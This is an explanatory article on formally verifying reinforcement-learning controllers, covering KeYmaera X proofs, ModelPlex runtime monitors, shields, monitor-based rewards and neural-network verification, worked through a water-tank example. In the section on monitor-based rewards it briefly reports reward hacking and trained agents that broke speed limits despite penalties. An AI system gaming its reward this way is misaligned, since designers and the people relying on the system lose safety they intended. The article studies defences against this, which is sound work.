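For the tank, the user enters J when applying the loop rule, which produces the three conditions above. Further rules split the round into decision, demand and flow. The remaining questions are about real-number arithmetic, such as whether s > i, c ≤ T and h + (T − c)(i − s) ≥ h_min together imply h ≥ h_min. An algorithm called quantifier elimination can decide every question of this kind, though it may take a very long time. KeYmaera X passes these questions to an external program, either Mathematica or Z3.

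Much of this can be automated once the invariants are known. For polynomial differential equations, Platzer reports that dL can always prove or disprove that a proposed formula is an invariant. No such procedure exists for hybrid systems as a whole. *HHLPy* (2022) presents another verification tool for hybrid systems, with a similar division of work. A person annotates the program with invariants for its loops and differential equations and names the rules to use for the equations, and the tool does the rest. Adelt and colleagues call their approach "semi-automatic".

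*Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022) reports that many of the techniques it uses had predecessors that turned out to be unsound, meaning that they could prove false claims. KeYmaera X guards against this by allowing only a small core to create proofs. According to Platzer, this core is a few thousand lines of code. *Implicit and Explicit Proof Management in KeYmaera X* (2021) explains that the core issues a record of the conclusion and the subgoals still open. The user interface passes this record back with a rule, and the core returns an updated record. A mistake in the interface or in an automatic search strategy can make a proof fail, but it can't make the core accept a wrong step.

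The rules could also be wrong. Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues therefore proved dL sound in two independent theorem provers, Isabelle/HOL and Coq, in *Formally Verified Differential Dynamic Logic*. The arithmetic is probably the least reliable part. Platzer notes that verified implementations of the decision procedures exist but can't yet compete with unverified ones on high-degree polynomials. The Münster group used Mathematica for most of the proofs about its factory robot and Z3 for the others, so those results also depend on the two programs being correct.

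A system's size can also make it hard to prove safe. The Münster page lists a proof that a temperature controller does not switch on and off too rapidly, but no proof of the same property for the complete system with all its blocks written out. This is one reason the group replaces ordinary components, as well as agents, with their contracts.

### Any length of time and any numbers

The induction for the tank does not use the total running time, because J depends only on the time since the last decision and each round preserves it. The proof is therefore no longer for ten years of decisions made every ten seconds, about 32 million rounds, than for a single round.

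The proof also contains no specific numbers. KeYmaera X proves that a formula is valid, meaning true in every state, and h_min, T and i are variables that can take any value the assumptions allow. The same proof therefore covers, for example, tanks with minimums of 1 metre and 3 metres, and sample times of ten seconds and a minute.

The agent's obligation depends on the numbers. If the operator doubles the sample time to 20 seconds, the largest permitted limit at 1.5 m falls from 0.07 to 0.045 m/s. The system proof still holds unchanged, but an agent trained for the old sample time may now break its contract. Anyone who had proved that the network keeps the contract would have to prove it again.

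### Goals, translation errors and wrong physics

An agent that keeps the supply closed forever satisfies its contract, like the car that never moves. Proving that the contract allows good service would not show that the agent provides it. A safety proof carries over to the agent because it covers every run the contract allows, including all of the agent's. But a proof that a goal can be reached shows only that some run reaches it, and the agent may never take that run. In Platzer's refinement rule for ⟨α⟩φ, the inference therefore goes from the more specific system to the more general one, which can reach any goal the specific one can.

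⟨α⟩φ is also too weak for this purpose, because it only requires φ to be reachable when every open choice, including the town's demand, turns out well. In Platzer's differential game logic, one player could choose the supply limit and the other the demand, and a formula could then state that the first player has a strategy that wins whatever the second does. Even this would show only that a good policy exists, not that training has found it. Guaranteeing a minimum supply from a particular agent requires writing that minimum into the contract, as with the hospital, and checking that the agent can always meet it.

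The translation from Simulink could also introduce errors. MathWorks describes the behaviour of Simulink models only informally, so there is no official formal definition to check a translation against. Researchers can write their own definition and prove the translation correct for it, but they then have to compare that definition with the simulator.

A translation error that leaves runs out of the dL model is worse than one that adds runs the Simulink model lacks, because missing runs may make a false claim provable. Extra runs may make a true claim impossible to prove, but the engineer will notice that. Suppose the simulation uses a demand curve that peaks at 0.04 m/s, and the dL model keeps that peak instead of allowing any demand up to s. If the level in the model starts at 1.5 m, it is then at least 1.3 m after ten seconds, whatever limit the agent sets. The engineer could therefore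 prove that a contract permitting a limit of 0.09 m/s is safe, even though a real town drawing water at that limit would bring the tank down to 0.8 m.

Even a perfect translation of the model can't correct errors in its physics. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* notes that the continuous part of a model is often "an assumption about how the world behaves", and the conditions on the controller follow from it. The tank model assumes that the inflow stays constant between decisions. Suppose the agent sets a limit of 0.07 m/s when the level is 1.5 m, the town draws water at that rate, and the inflow pump fails after five seconds. The level is then 1.25 m, and with no water coming in it falls to 0.9 m before the agent can decide again, even though the agent has kept its contract throughout.

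## How is a running agent made to keep its contract?

A trained network can still choose a supply limit that the contract forbids. Suppose the tank is at 1.5 m with an inflow of 0.02 m/s. The contract then allows limits up to 0.07 m/s, but the agent proposes 0.09 m/s. A program between the agent and the valve can check the proposal before any water moves. The program needs a formula it can evaluate in time and a rule for what to send to the valve when a proposal fails the check.

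### From a proved envelope to a formula

Keeping the agent to its contract requires checking, before each step, whether the verified model could have taken the same step. Checking the water level itself would be easiest, but Mitsch and Platzer (2016) explain in *ModelPlex* that this is too late, because the accident has already happened by the time the safety property fails. If the town draws water at the limit of 0.09 m/s, the level falls below the minimum after about seven seconds, and the gauge gives no warning before then. Checking the invariant can also be too late, because the safety proof only covers controllers that start from a state in which the invariant is true.

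ModelPlex derives this check from the hybrid program. It compares the values before a step with the values after it, which carry a plus sign. For the tank, the question is whether

⟨agent⟩ (s = s⁺ ∧ c = c⁺)

is true, which means that at least one run of `agent` turns the old values into the new ones. A computer can't evaluate this formula directly, since it contains a free choice among infinitely many limits, and in larger models also loops and differential equations. ModelPlex therefore applies the rules of dL until only arithmetic is left. When a decision is due, this takes two steps:

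```
⟨s := *; ?(s ≥ 0 ∧ h + T·(i − s) ≥ h_min); c := 0⟩ (s = s⁺ ∧ c = c⁺)

there is an s with   s ≥ 0 ∧ h + T·(i − s) ≥ h_min ∧ s = s⁺ ∧ 0 = c⁺

s⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ h + T·(i − s⁺) ≥ h_min ∧ c⁺ = 0
```

The second line gives the conditions for a successful run. In the third line, the equation s = s⁺ fixes the value of s, so there is nothing left to search for. A decision also mustn't change the level or the inflow, which adds h⁺ = h ∧ i⁺ = i. The monitor that Prebet and colleagues give for the crude car has the same parts: p⁺ = p ∧ p + T·v⁺ > 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0.

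The main condition is the contract's guarantee with s⁺ in place of s, so the monitor rejects 0.09 and accepts 0.07.

An accepted action is safe because the proof in KeYmaera X shows that every run of the model is safe, and the monitor shows that some run of the model makes this step. A stricter formula that implies the original one would also be a correct monitor. It might reject harmless actions, but it would never accept a forbidden one.

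In this small example, an engineer could have copied the test out of `agent` by hand, but with larger models this easily introduces mistakes. Mitsch and Platzer use their own example of a water tank that must not overflow, and derive a monitor for a whole round of control and flow. An engineer writing this monitor by hand might require the clock to read zero at the end of the flow, because the program sets it to zero at the start, even though it runs throughout the flow. They might also forget that the domain of a differential equation has to hold at the start of the flow as well as at the end. Deriving the monitor by proof rules prevents such mistakes. The first version of ModelPlex produced bulky monitors, which an unverified program then simplified, so their correctness had to be proved again. The 2016 version derives and simplifies monitors inside KeYmaera X and produces a proof with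 each one.

The expensive steps, such as quantifier elimination, happen before the system runs. At run time, the tank's monitor needs a subtraction, a multiplication, an addition and a few comparisons. (Mitsch and Platzer call this a controller monitor, and derive other monitors that compare the plant with its model.)

However, the formula uses exact real numbers, while a computer rounds them. A proposal of exactly 0.07 is on the edge of the permitted range, but 0.07 has no exact binary representation, so a rounding error may determine whether the monitor accepts it. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built a chain of tools that turns a verified dL model into an executable program with verified monitors, and tested the result on off-the-shelf robot hardware. According to Prebet and colleagues, the chain includes provably correct machine arithmetic. The main remaining assumption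 is that the physical surroundings behave like the model, and the monitors check this while the program runs.

### Three ways to deal with a refused action

Suppose the network returns a probability for each limit instead of a single limit: 50 per cent for 0.09 m/s, 30 per cent for 0.04 and 20 per cent for 0.07. The monitor rejects 0.09. The table shows what the valve might receive instead.

| Response | Limit sent to the valve | Level after 10 s if the town draws all it may |
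|---|---|---|
| Fallback controller that closes the supply | 0 m/s | 1.7 m |
| Fallback controller that passes on the inflow | 0.02 m/s | 1.5 m |
| Nearest permitted action | 0.07 m/s | 1.0 m |
| Most probable permitted action | 0.04 m/s | 1.3 m |

All four are safe, since each limit satisfies the contract. They differ in how well the town is served.

The idea of handing over to a fallback controller comes from the Simplex architecture, which Mitsch and Platzer describe as designed for switching between verified and unverified controllers. The unverified controller runs the system until an emergency, when the verified one takes over. In Mitsch and Platzer's own method, the fallback comes from the model, whose controller has already been proved safe. The fallback only has to return one permitted action in every state.

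A crude fallback can make a system nearly useless. Suppose the agent proposes 0.09 m/s at every decision, and the town always draws as much as it is allowed. Each time the monitor refuses the proposal, the fallback closes the supply for ten seconds and the level rises by 0.2 m. Once the level reaches at least 1.7 m, the monitor accepts the proposal, the town draws the tank down by 0.7 m, and the refusals begin again. In the long run, the town has water in only two out of every nine intervals. If the program instead cut each proposal down to the nearest permitted limit, the town would get 0.07 m/s for the first ten seconds and a steady 0.02 m/s from then on. The long-run average is the same in both cases, because it can't exceed the inflow, but in the second case the supply is never cut off. In a vehicle, the agent and the fallback can work against each other in the same way, so that the vehicle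 never gets anywhere.

The tank's program returns control to the agent at the next decision. Other designs need an explicit rule for this. Neural Simplex returns control to the learned controller when that is safe, according to *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Qian and Mitsch, 2023).

Replacing an action by the nearest permitted one is simple for the tank, where the program sends the smaller of s and i + (h − h_min)/T. But this method requires a sensible way to measure the distance between actions. If a car may brake, hold its speed or change lanes, it is not obvious which of these actions are closest to each other. If the permitted set has a complicated shape, the program also has to solve an optimisation problem before every action.

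Fulton and Platzer's method, Justified Speculative Control, removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. The program evaluates the ModelPlex monitor for each possible action, and the agent picks from those that pass. Prebet and colleagues describe the version for neural networks, in which the agent takes the permitted action with the highest probability. They consider a plain fallback too conservative here, because rejecting a network's first choice is no reason to ignore its second. Evaluating every action is easy for a list of ten limits, but a continuous range has infinitely many values, so the designer has to divide it into steps or use another response.

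The guarantee that Fulton and Platzer proved for learning agents holds only while observations match the model. When they don't, the agent gives up on efficiency and tries to return to states that the model describes. The experiments tested several variants of the method on a simple model of adaptive cruise control. The shielded agents kept the performance benefits of reinforcement learning, and using the verification results made learning faster. This was an easy test, though, because there were few actions and somebody had already worked out the contract.

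### Shields computed from a finite model

So far, a person has had to find the worst-case reaction and write the contract. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute the permitted actions automatically from a requirement in temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For the tank, the requirement could be "the level is always at least 1.0 m". Temporal logic can also express rules about the order of events, such as "after a change, leave the valve alone for two steps".

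The computation treats control as a game between the agent and its environment. A finite model of the tank has levels from 1.0 m to 2.0 m (full) in steps of 0.1 m, and rounds of ten seconds. At first, all eleven levels count as safe. The algorithm then removes every level from which each available action could lead outside the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the original tank, the agent can always close the supply, so the algorithm removes no levels. When the hospital must be able to draw 0.03 m/s, the level can fall by at least 0.1 m per round whatever the agent does. The algorithm removes 1.0 m in its first pass, 1.1 m in its second, and so on until it removes 2.0 m in its eleventh and no levels remain. This shows that the requirement is impossible to meet, which the ordinary safety proof in dL does not reveal.

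If some levels remain, the shield permits an action exactly when all its possible results are among them. The algorithm thus finds an invariant, the set of remaining levels, and ensures that each level in it has a permitted action. dL leaves both jobs to the engineer. However, the algorithm needs a finite model, and Qian and Mitsch point out that shields of this kind mostly deal with discrete environments.

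Alshiekh and colleagues' shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions before each choice or checks the choice afterwards and corrects it only if it would violate the requirement. For example, if an agent in a maze proposed a step into a wall, the shield would turn it to the right. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the guarantee that, in the second arrangement, the agent and the shield together never violate the formula. This guarantee applies to the model from which the shield was computed, so whether it holds for a physical plant depends on how the finite model relates to the continuous one.

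### A grid filled in by simulation

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) play the same game on a grid laid over the continuous states. For each cell and action, they need to know which cells the system can reach by the next decision. They prove that if the grid records every possible move, a strategy that is safe on the grid is also safe in the system.

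Finding every possible move can take doubly exponential time even for a bouncing ball, and is undecidable for some systems with trigonometric functions. Brorholt and colleagues therefore pick evenly spaced points in each cell, simulate one period from each, and record where the simulations end. The game omits any possible move that doesn't occur in these simulations.

Sampling can miss starting levels from which an action is unsafe. Suppose one cell in the tank example covers levels from 1.5 to 1.6 m, and the action limits the town's draw to 0.072 m/s. Simulations from 1.525 and 1.575 m, with the town drawing the full limit, end at 1.005 and 1.055 m, so the shield permits the action throughout the cell. But a tank that starts at 1.51 m ends at 0.99 m, outside the safe set. With sampling, there is therefore no guarantee that every permitted action keeps the system in the safe set. The induction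 over unlimited time also fails, because it needs that guarantee at every step. More samples make such gaps rarer but do not show that none remain.

Another limitation, not caused by sampling, is that Brorholt and colleagues define a run as safe if its state is safe each time the agent makes a decision. The car from the introduction, which hits the wall between two decisions, would count as safe unless the model recorded the collision as part of its state.

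In their main example, a player has to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it at the right moments, with a decision every 0.1 seconds. To test a shield, they let an agent choose at random among the permitted actions for a million episodes, since a trained agent might already behave well and leave the shield untested. On a grid of 900,000 cells, the test found an unsafe run with two sample points per dimension and none with four.

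For comparison, they built a shield with JuliaReach, a tool that computes sets guaranteed to contain every reachable state. On a grid of 3.6 million cells, this took 41 hours, while sampling with four points per dimension took 19 minutes. A coarser time step cut JuliaReach's time to 24.5 hours but made its sets so large that even the starting state counted as unsafe. The 41-hour shield and the sampled one largely agreed, with JuliaReach slightly more pessimistic. The sampled shield was therefore probably a good one, but checking this required the 41-hour computation.

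They also built shields for a cruise control, a voltage converter and an oil pump. Tests found no unsafe runs, and for each shield they put the probability of a safe episode at 99.9995 per cent or more, with 99 per cent confidence. This is strong evidence that a single episode will be safe, but weaker evidence for a machine that runs all the time. The data don't exclude a failure rate of 5 in a million episodes. A year contains about 263,000 two-minute episodes, so that rate would mean more than one failure a year. A random agent is also a fairly weak test, because an agent trained to maximise reward is more likely to find a high-reward action that the shield wrongly permits.

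For the voltage converter on the coarsest grid, two samples per dimension produced a shield that passed the test, but with three or four, the starting state was classified as unsafe. Every sampled move is a real one, so an exact computation on the same grid would also have classified that state as unsafe. Two samples produced a shield only because they missed some moves. A finer grid solved the problem but needed five times as many cells.

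The computation needed for a grid shield grows quickly with the number of variables, because both the cells and the sample points multiply with each dimension. It took up to 5 hours and 23 minutes for the oil pump, which had the most dimensions. A grid shield also applies to only one set of parameter values, whereas the tank's formula holds for any sample time and any minimum level. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) addresses this later limitation by dealing with requirements that contain parameters. Raeesi, Khosravi and Sarhadi (2025) base a shield for autonomous vehicles on reachable zonotopes, which are symmetric polytopes that represent whole sets of states instead of single samples.

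### During training or only afterwards?

An engineer can use a shield from the start of training, or train the agent without one and add it before deployment. An agent that learns on real equipment practically has to be shielded from the start, because an unshielded beginner will sooner or later empty the tank. In simulation both are possible, and Brorholt and colleagues compared them. They trained agents with a shield, agents that received one only after training, and agents that never had one. The last two kinds received a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 points for violating safety during training. They repeated each training ten times and evaluated every agent on 1,000 runs.

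The agents without a shield achieved the lowest costs when the penalty was low, but they violated safety. Higher penalties reduced the violations but did not reliably end them. Among the shielded agents, those that trained with the shield did better.

In the cruise-control task, the agent has to follow another car as closely as possible, and its penalty is the distance between them, added up over two minutes. When a shield intervenes, more than one safe action may be available, so Brorholt and colleagues also tried several ways of choosing among them.

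| Shield | How it chooses when it intervenes | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added after training | At random | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Added after training | To minimise interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Added after training | To minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Added after training | The agent's highest-rated safe action | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Active during training | Not applicable | 6,912 | Not applicable |

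Training with the shield lowered the cost by 39 per cent compared with choosing a replacement action at random, and no rule for choosing a replacement after training came close. Using the agent's second choice was no better than choosing at random. This casts some doubt on following a network's ranking when its highest-rated action is forbidden, at least if the network trained without a shield. Such a network has learned which actions work when it can keep following its own policy. An intervention may put it in a state that this policy would never have reached, where its ratings are less reliable. However, the task has only three actions, so there were few replacements to choose from.

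A shield during training also narrows the search, because the agent doesn't spend time on states it will never be allowed to visit. Brorholt and colleagues observed faster convergence and a simpler strategy for the ball. If the set of permitted actions depends only on the current state, the shielded task is itself a Markov decision process with fewer actions, so a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes will also converge on this one. It converges to the best policy that the shield permits, so a contract that is too strict permanently reduces the agent's reward. If the shield has a memory, for a rule such as "leave the valve alone for two steps", the agent must be able to observe the contents of that memory. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss the conditions that a shield has to meet to preserve convergence.

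The main objection to shielding is that an agent comes to depend on its shield. Suppose the shield cuts every excessive limit down to 0.07 m/s and the agent receives the usual reward. Proposing 0.09 or even 5 then has the same result as proposing 0.07, so the agent has no reason to learn where the shield's cutoff is. If the shield instead removes actions before the agent chooses, the agent never tries them, and the network's ratings for them are only a by-product of training on other actions. Either way, the network may be dangerous without the shield. Qian and Mitsch note that using shields in training can harm safety in operation unless the agent also learns to return to safe states. An agent that was never trained with the tank below 1.0 m will not have learned what to do if a burst pipe drains it below that level.

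The objection seems right about the network, but it is a reason to keep the shield as part of the controller after training, not a reason to train without it. An engineer who plans to remove the shield later should at least penalise the agent for each intervention and do some of the training in simulation, starting from states outside the permitted range.

### Rewards built from monitors

A monitor's verdict is only yes or no, which tells an agent little about how far off it was. Qian and Mitsch turn the monitor into a number that can be used in the reward. A condition of the form θ ≥ 0 contributes the value of θ, "and" becomes the minimum, and "or" becomes the maximum. For the tank, this gives

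min(s⁺, h + T(i − s⁺) − h_min)

The monitor always accepts an action with a positive score and rejects one with a negative score. At 1.5 m, a proposal of 0.09 scores −0.2 and a proposal of 0.08 scores −0.1. Both are forbidden, but the higher score signals to the agent that the second is closer to being allowed.

Qian and Mitsch leave satisfied equations out of the minimum. A satisfied equation, such as c⁺ = 0 in the tank's monitor, scores exactly zero because there is only one way to satisfy it. If it were included, the minimum could never rise above zero, and all permitted actions would score the same.

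The score also mixes units. A proposal of 0.04 m/s scores min(0.04, 0.3), which makes little sense because the first number is a flow and the second a level. Qian and Mitsch let the designer rescale parts of the score in any way that preserves the sign. Cubing is meant to punish violations harder, but it shrinks small ones, turning −0.2 into −0.008. In one of their examples, they use the cube root for small violations and the cube for large ones.

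The simplest reward adds the score only when the monitor rejects an action. If the agent also earned points for being well inside the permitted range, an overcautious limit might earn the most reward.

They tried this on a simulated vehicle that has to drive as fast as possible without exceeding posted limits of 50, 80, 40 and 50 km/h. The monitor came from a verified model of a train protection system. The baseline was a hand-written reward with penalties for slow driving, energy use, jerky movement and speeding. The new rewards replaced the speeding penalty with the monitor's score. Training converged after 1,250 rounds with the simplest new reward, against 3,000 with the baseline, but the learning rates differed by a factor of ten, so the reward may not be the only reason. The baseline agent still scored best on the hand-written reward and drove closest to the limit.

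Some agents trained with the simplest version kept to the speed limits, while others broke them, typically as they approached a lower limit. Qian and Mitsch also tested a deliberately unusual rule that required the vehicle to meet a speed limit only by the end of its zone. Two of the three rewards they tried with this rule produced agents that satisfied the monitor. The third, which used rescaled speeds, produced an agent that was still too fast when it entered the 40 km/h zone.

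These violations are unsurprising because a reward affects which policy training is likely to produce but does not check the actions that policy takes. An agent can earn more reward overall by accepting a finite penalty, as with the agent that crashed once in a thousand runs. Even if the best policy under a given reward is safe, training may produce a different one, or the network may behave badly in a state it did not encounter in training. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) also mentions reward hacking, in which an agent collects a high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

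One of Qian and Mitsch's variants uses potential-based shaping, which gives the agent extra reward for moving to states with a higher "potential", here a measure of safety, and takes the same amount away when it moves back. Its attraction is that it provably keeps the best policy the same as under the original reward. The extra reward can speed up learning, but if the best policy was unsafe under the original reward, it remains unsafe.

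Qian and Mitsch suggest adding a dL-based shield for the agents that still violated safety. These agents would also depend less on the shield, because the score encourages them to learn the limits even when the shield would have corrected them.

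## Can a trained network itself be proved to keep its contract?

A shield has to work for as long as the agent does, and the network may be dangerous without it. The agent wouldn't need a shield if someone proved that its network never chooses a forbidden action. Testing can't prove this, because the agent may face infinitely many states.

Existing programs can prove statements about a network's inputs and outputs. This open-loop verification leaves out the plant, so it can't establish safety alone. Suppose a verifier proves that a network never sets the tank's supply limit above 0.07 m/s. The town could still draw the tank down from 1.1 m to 0.6 m in ten seconds. Somebody first has to work out which input-output statement would make the tank safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) derives that statement from the safety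 proof in dL. Its method is called VerSAILLE, short for "Verifiably Safe AI via Logically Linked Envelopes".

### From the monitor to a statement about the network

VerSAILLE starts with an envelope that somebody has already proved safe, and with the invariant from that proof. ModelPlex turns the envelope into a monitor, as it does for a shield. A shield evaluates the monitor for one proposed action at a time, whereas VerSAILLE requires the network to pass it in every state that satisfies the invariant:

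for every state x: invariant(x) → monitor(x, g(x))

Here g(x) is the action that the network returns in state x. A verifier searches for a counterexample, a state that satisfies the invariant but where the network's action fails the monitor. If the search covers all states and finds no counterexample, the statement is true.

For the tank, with h_min = 1 m and T = 10 s, the statement is

h ≥ 1 ∧ i ≥ 0 → g(h, i) ≥ 0 ∧ h + 10·(i − g(h, i)) ≥ 1

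(At the moment of a decision, the tank's invariant J reduces to h ≥ 1.)

The statement contains no differential equation, but it is enough to establish that the whole loop is safe for unlimited time. Whenever the invariant is true at a decision, the network's action passes the monitor, so the envelope allows that action. By the induction in the dL proof, the invariant is then true at the next decision and every later one.

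To state this as a theorem in dL, one needs a hybrid program that behaves exactly like the network. Teuber and colleagues call it the network's nondeterministic mirror. For the tank it would be

```
s⁺ := *;  ?(s⁺ = g(h, i));  s := s⁺
```

The program guesses a limit, and the test discards every run in which the guess differs from the network's output. If a sound verifier finds no counterexample, then by the theorem the original safety claim is also valid with the mirror in place of the envelope. For a real network, the test would be a formula with variables for every neuron, far too large for a dL proof, but nobody has to write it down because the theorem only requires that it exist. However, the search for counterexamples takes place outside KeYmaera X, so the small trusted core does not check it. If a bug causes the verifier to miss a counterexample, the conclusion may be false.

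### A network with one neuron

Suppose the inflow is 0.02 m/s and the network consists of a single neuron:

s = max(0, k·(h − 1))

The function max(0, ·) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, one of the most common building blocks of neural networks. The gain k is the number that training would adjust. For h ≥ 1, the neuron returns k(h − 1), which is never negative. Inserting it into the second condition gives

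(1 − 10k)(h − 1) + 0.2 ≥ 0

With k = 0.1, the left side is 0.2 at every level, so the network keeps its contract for every h ≥ 1. In the worst case, the tank is at 1.2 m at the next decision. (This network always picks the largest limit allowed by the stricter contract that ignores the inflow.)

With k = 0.12, the left side is 0.2 − 0.2(h − 1), which is negative for every level above 2 m. At 3 m, for example, the network sets a limit of 0.24 m/s. In ten seconds, the town can then lower the level by 2.2 m, to 0.8 m.

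Simulations could easily miss this, because few people would look for a shortage when the tank is full. If every run started between 1 and 2 m and the town always drew at least as much water as flowed in, the level would never rise above 2 m and the network would pass every check.

The network with k = 0.12 is safe, however, in a tank that can't hold more than 2 m. VerSAILLE lets the engineer restrict each variable to a range by adding a test to the plant that discards runs outside the range. The envelope's proof stays valid because removing runs can't make a safe system unsafe. This is useful for networks that have only been trained on part of the state space, but something, such as an overflow pipe at 2 m, has to keep the real system inside the range. A lack of training data above 2 m doesn't prevent the level from rising past it.

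Whether the contract holds can also depend on the inflow, i. With k = 0.1, the contract holds for any non-negative inflow, but with k = 0.12 it fails when the level is above 1 + 50i metres. At an inflow of 0.01 m/s, for example, the network is unsafe above 1.5 m. A proof for one inflow may therefore not hold for another, so a verifier should treat the inflow as a variable.

### Squares, products and "or"

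The tank's statement suits ordinary network verifiers because, once T is set to a number, it is linear, with no product of two variables. Verifiers share a standard input format, in which the user gives linear conditions on the inputs and a list of forbidden output regions with linear boundaries.

Contracts for moving bodies rarely fit this format. In Teuber and colleagues' model of adaptive cruise control, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let p be the distance between them, v the rate at which it changes (negative when the gap is closing), and B the strongest braking. The invariant requires p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v², so that the gap is at least the braking distance v²/(2B). The agent may keep its speed if

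2B(p + Tv) > v²

which means that the gap left after T seconds must exceed the braking distance. With B = 100 and T = 0.1, the values used in the study, take a gap of 5 that is closing at 25. The braking distance is 3.125, so the state satisfies the invariant. But after 0.1 seconds at the same speed the gap would be only 2.5, so the contract forbids keeping the speed.

This condition contains the square of an input. The condition for choosing some other acceleration a contains (v + T·a)², which includes a product of the network's input v and its output a. The monitor accepts an action in three cases: the action is full braking, it keeps the speed constant and meets one condition, or it has another value and meets several conditions, one of which contains a further "or". For aircraft, the formulas had up to 112 different elementary conditions.

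General-purpose solvers for nonlinear arithmetic accept such formulas, but the formula must then include the whole network. Teuber and colleagues gave six solvers a cruise-control network with 256 ReLUs. Mathematica ran out of memory, three solvers had no answer after 12 hours, and the other two returned "unknown". The results were the same for a retrained version of the network.

### How Mosaic splits the query

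Teuber and colleagues therefore developed an algorithm, Mosaic, that breaks a nonlinear query into linear ones that existing verifiers can handle. They implemented it in NCubeV, the tool that later found the unsafe regions in the highway network.

Mosaic first encloses every nonlinear condition between linear ones. In the cruise-control model, for example, the invariant requires p ≥ v²/200. For values of v from 0 to 100, a crude linear substitute requires p ≥ 50 if v is above 50, and p ≥ 12.5 otherwise. Any state that meets the substitute also meets the real condition, but some states meet only the real condition. At v = 20, for instance, the real condition requires only p ≥ 2, so p = 10 satisfies it but fails the substitute. Mosaic therefore adds the linear conditions to the formula and keeps the original ones for later.

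The algorithm then divides the input space into tiles using a SAT solver, a program that finds combinations of true and false conditions that satisfy a logical formula. Each possible combination of linear input conditions defines one tile, and Mosaic collects all forbidden output regions that belong to it. The tiles don't overlap, so the network verifier has to compute the network's outputs only once for each part of the input space. Writing out every combination of conditions separately would repeat much of this work. Mosaic reduced up to 39 trillion such combinations to about 19,000 queries for one collision-avoidance network, and 2,400 combinations to 20 queries for cruise control.

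An existing verifier, nnenum, now searches each tile for possible counterexamples, using only the linear conditions. It tracks which ReLUs are active (have positive input). Wherever the same ReLUs are active, the whole network is a single linear function plus a constant. For instance, the tank's neuron outputs s = 0.12h − 0.12 whenever h is above 1 m. When nnenum finds a possible counterexample, Mosaic can extend it to a whole region and describe the network there with one simple formula.

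Some of these regions are false alarms caused by the crude bounds. Mosaic inserts the simple formula for the network into the original nonlinear conditions and uses an SMT solver, which combines logical search with arithmetic, to check whether the region contains a real violation. This check has only as many unknowns as the network has inputs, regardless of the number of neurons. With the coarsest bounds, the solver ruled out 1,889 false alarms for the larger cruise-control network.

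NCubeV is sound and complete for networks built from linear pieces, which means it reports "unsafe" exactly when the network violates the specification somewhere in the given range. It is sound because the linear bounds may flag false violations but never miss a real one, and complete because an exact check decides every flagged case. For one of the aircraft networks, the bounds produced only false alarms, and the exact check was needed to rule them out.

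In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs, since each may be active or inactive. Encoding the whole network for an exact nonlinear solver would make the running time doubly exponential.

### Cruise control, collision avoidance and an airship

The cruise-control study used two networks, one with two layers of 64 ReLUs and one with four. NCubeV took between 47 and 300 seconds to analyse each of these and a retrained version of the larger one. Finer bounds did not reliably shorten the analysis, because they also produce more queries. Analysing the larger network took 87 seconds with the coarsest bounds and 300 with the next finer ones.

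About 3 per cent of the larger network's inputs led to forbidden actions. Some of these inputs were near the state in the example above, a gap of 5 closing at 25, and a simulation that passed through this area ended in a crash. Teuber and colleagues then retrained the network, starting about 13 per cent of the training runs in the regions NCubeV had found. After two rounds of retraining, violations remained only at gaps below 0.08, with the gap changing at a rate between −2 and 0.1.

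NCubeV certified the network everywhere except in a small region, where an emergency-braking controller can take over. The paper's comparison of tools lists this network as safe on 100 per cent of the state space. Strictly, that guarantee holds only for the network and the braking controller together, because the proof does not rule out the car entering the small region from outside.

The second case study concerned a system that warns pilots of other aircraft. Earlier researchers had trained its networks to choose among nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at least 1,500 feet per minute". The previous advisory determines which network chooses the next one. Each network has 270 ReLUs, in six layers of 45. Teuber and colleagues could reuse an existing proved dL envelope for collision avoidance. They examined encounters with an intruder in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above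 or below, between 6 and 40 seconds before a possible near-collision.

| Previous advisory | Result | Run time | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 h | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 h | None |
| Descend at least 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at least 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
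| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

These times are for producing a complete list of regions. Finding the first counterexample took between two minutes and almost an hour and a half. In one counterexample, the previous advisory was to climb, and the network's new advisory was to reverse and descend. Six seconds later, the two aircraft nearly collided, although a permitted advisory would have avoided this.

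"Safe" has a narrow meaning in this table. The analysis left out the advisory "clear of conflict", and a partial search found counterexamples for the first two networks as well when the intruder was climbing or descending. Having two safe networks also doesn't make the whole warning system safe. If the "do not climb" network advises a descent, one of the unsafe networks makes the next decision.

In the third study, an airship had to avoid obstacles in turbulent wind. After 1.4 million training steps, the agent flew for 30,000 steps without a crash. Teuber and colleagues expected it to be safe or nearly so, but NCubeV found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The simulator drew the turbulence at random, so it almost never produced the sequences of gusts that cause a crash, whereas the contract covers the worst case. The analysis took 4.1 hours and confirmed 72 unsafe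 regions with concrete counterexamples. The exact solver had only four seconds per region, so some of the other suspicious regions may be false alarms.

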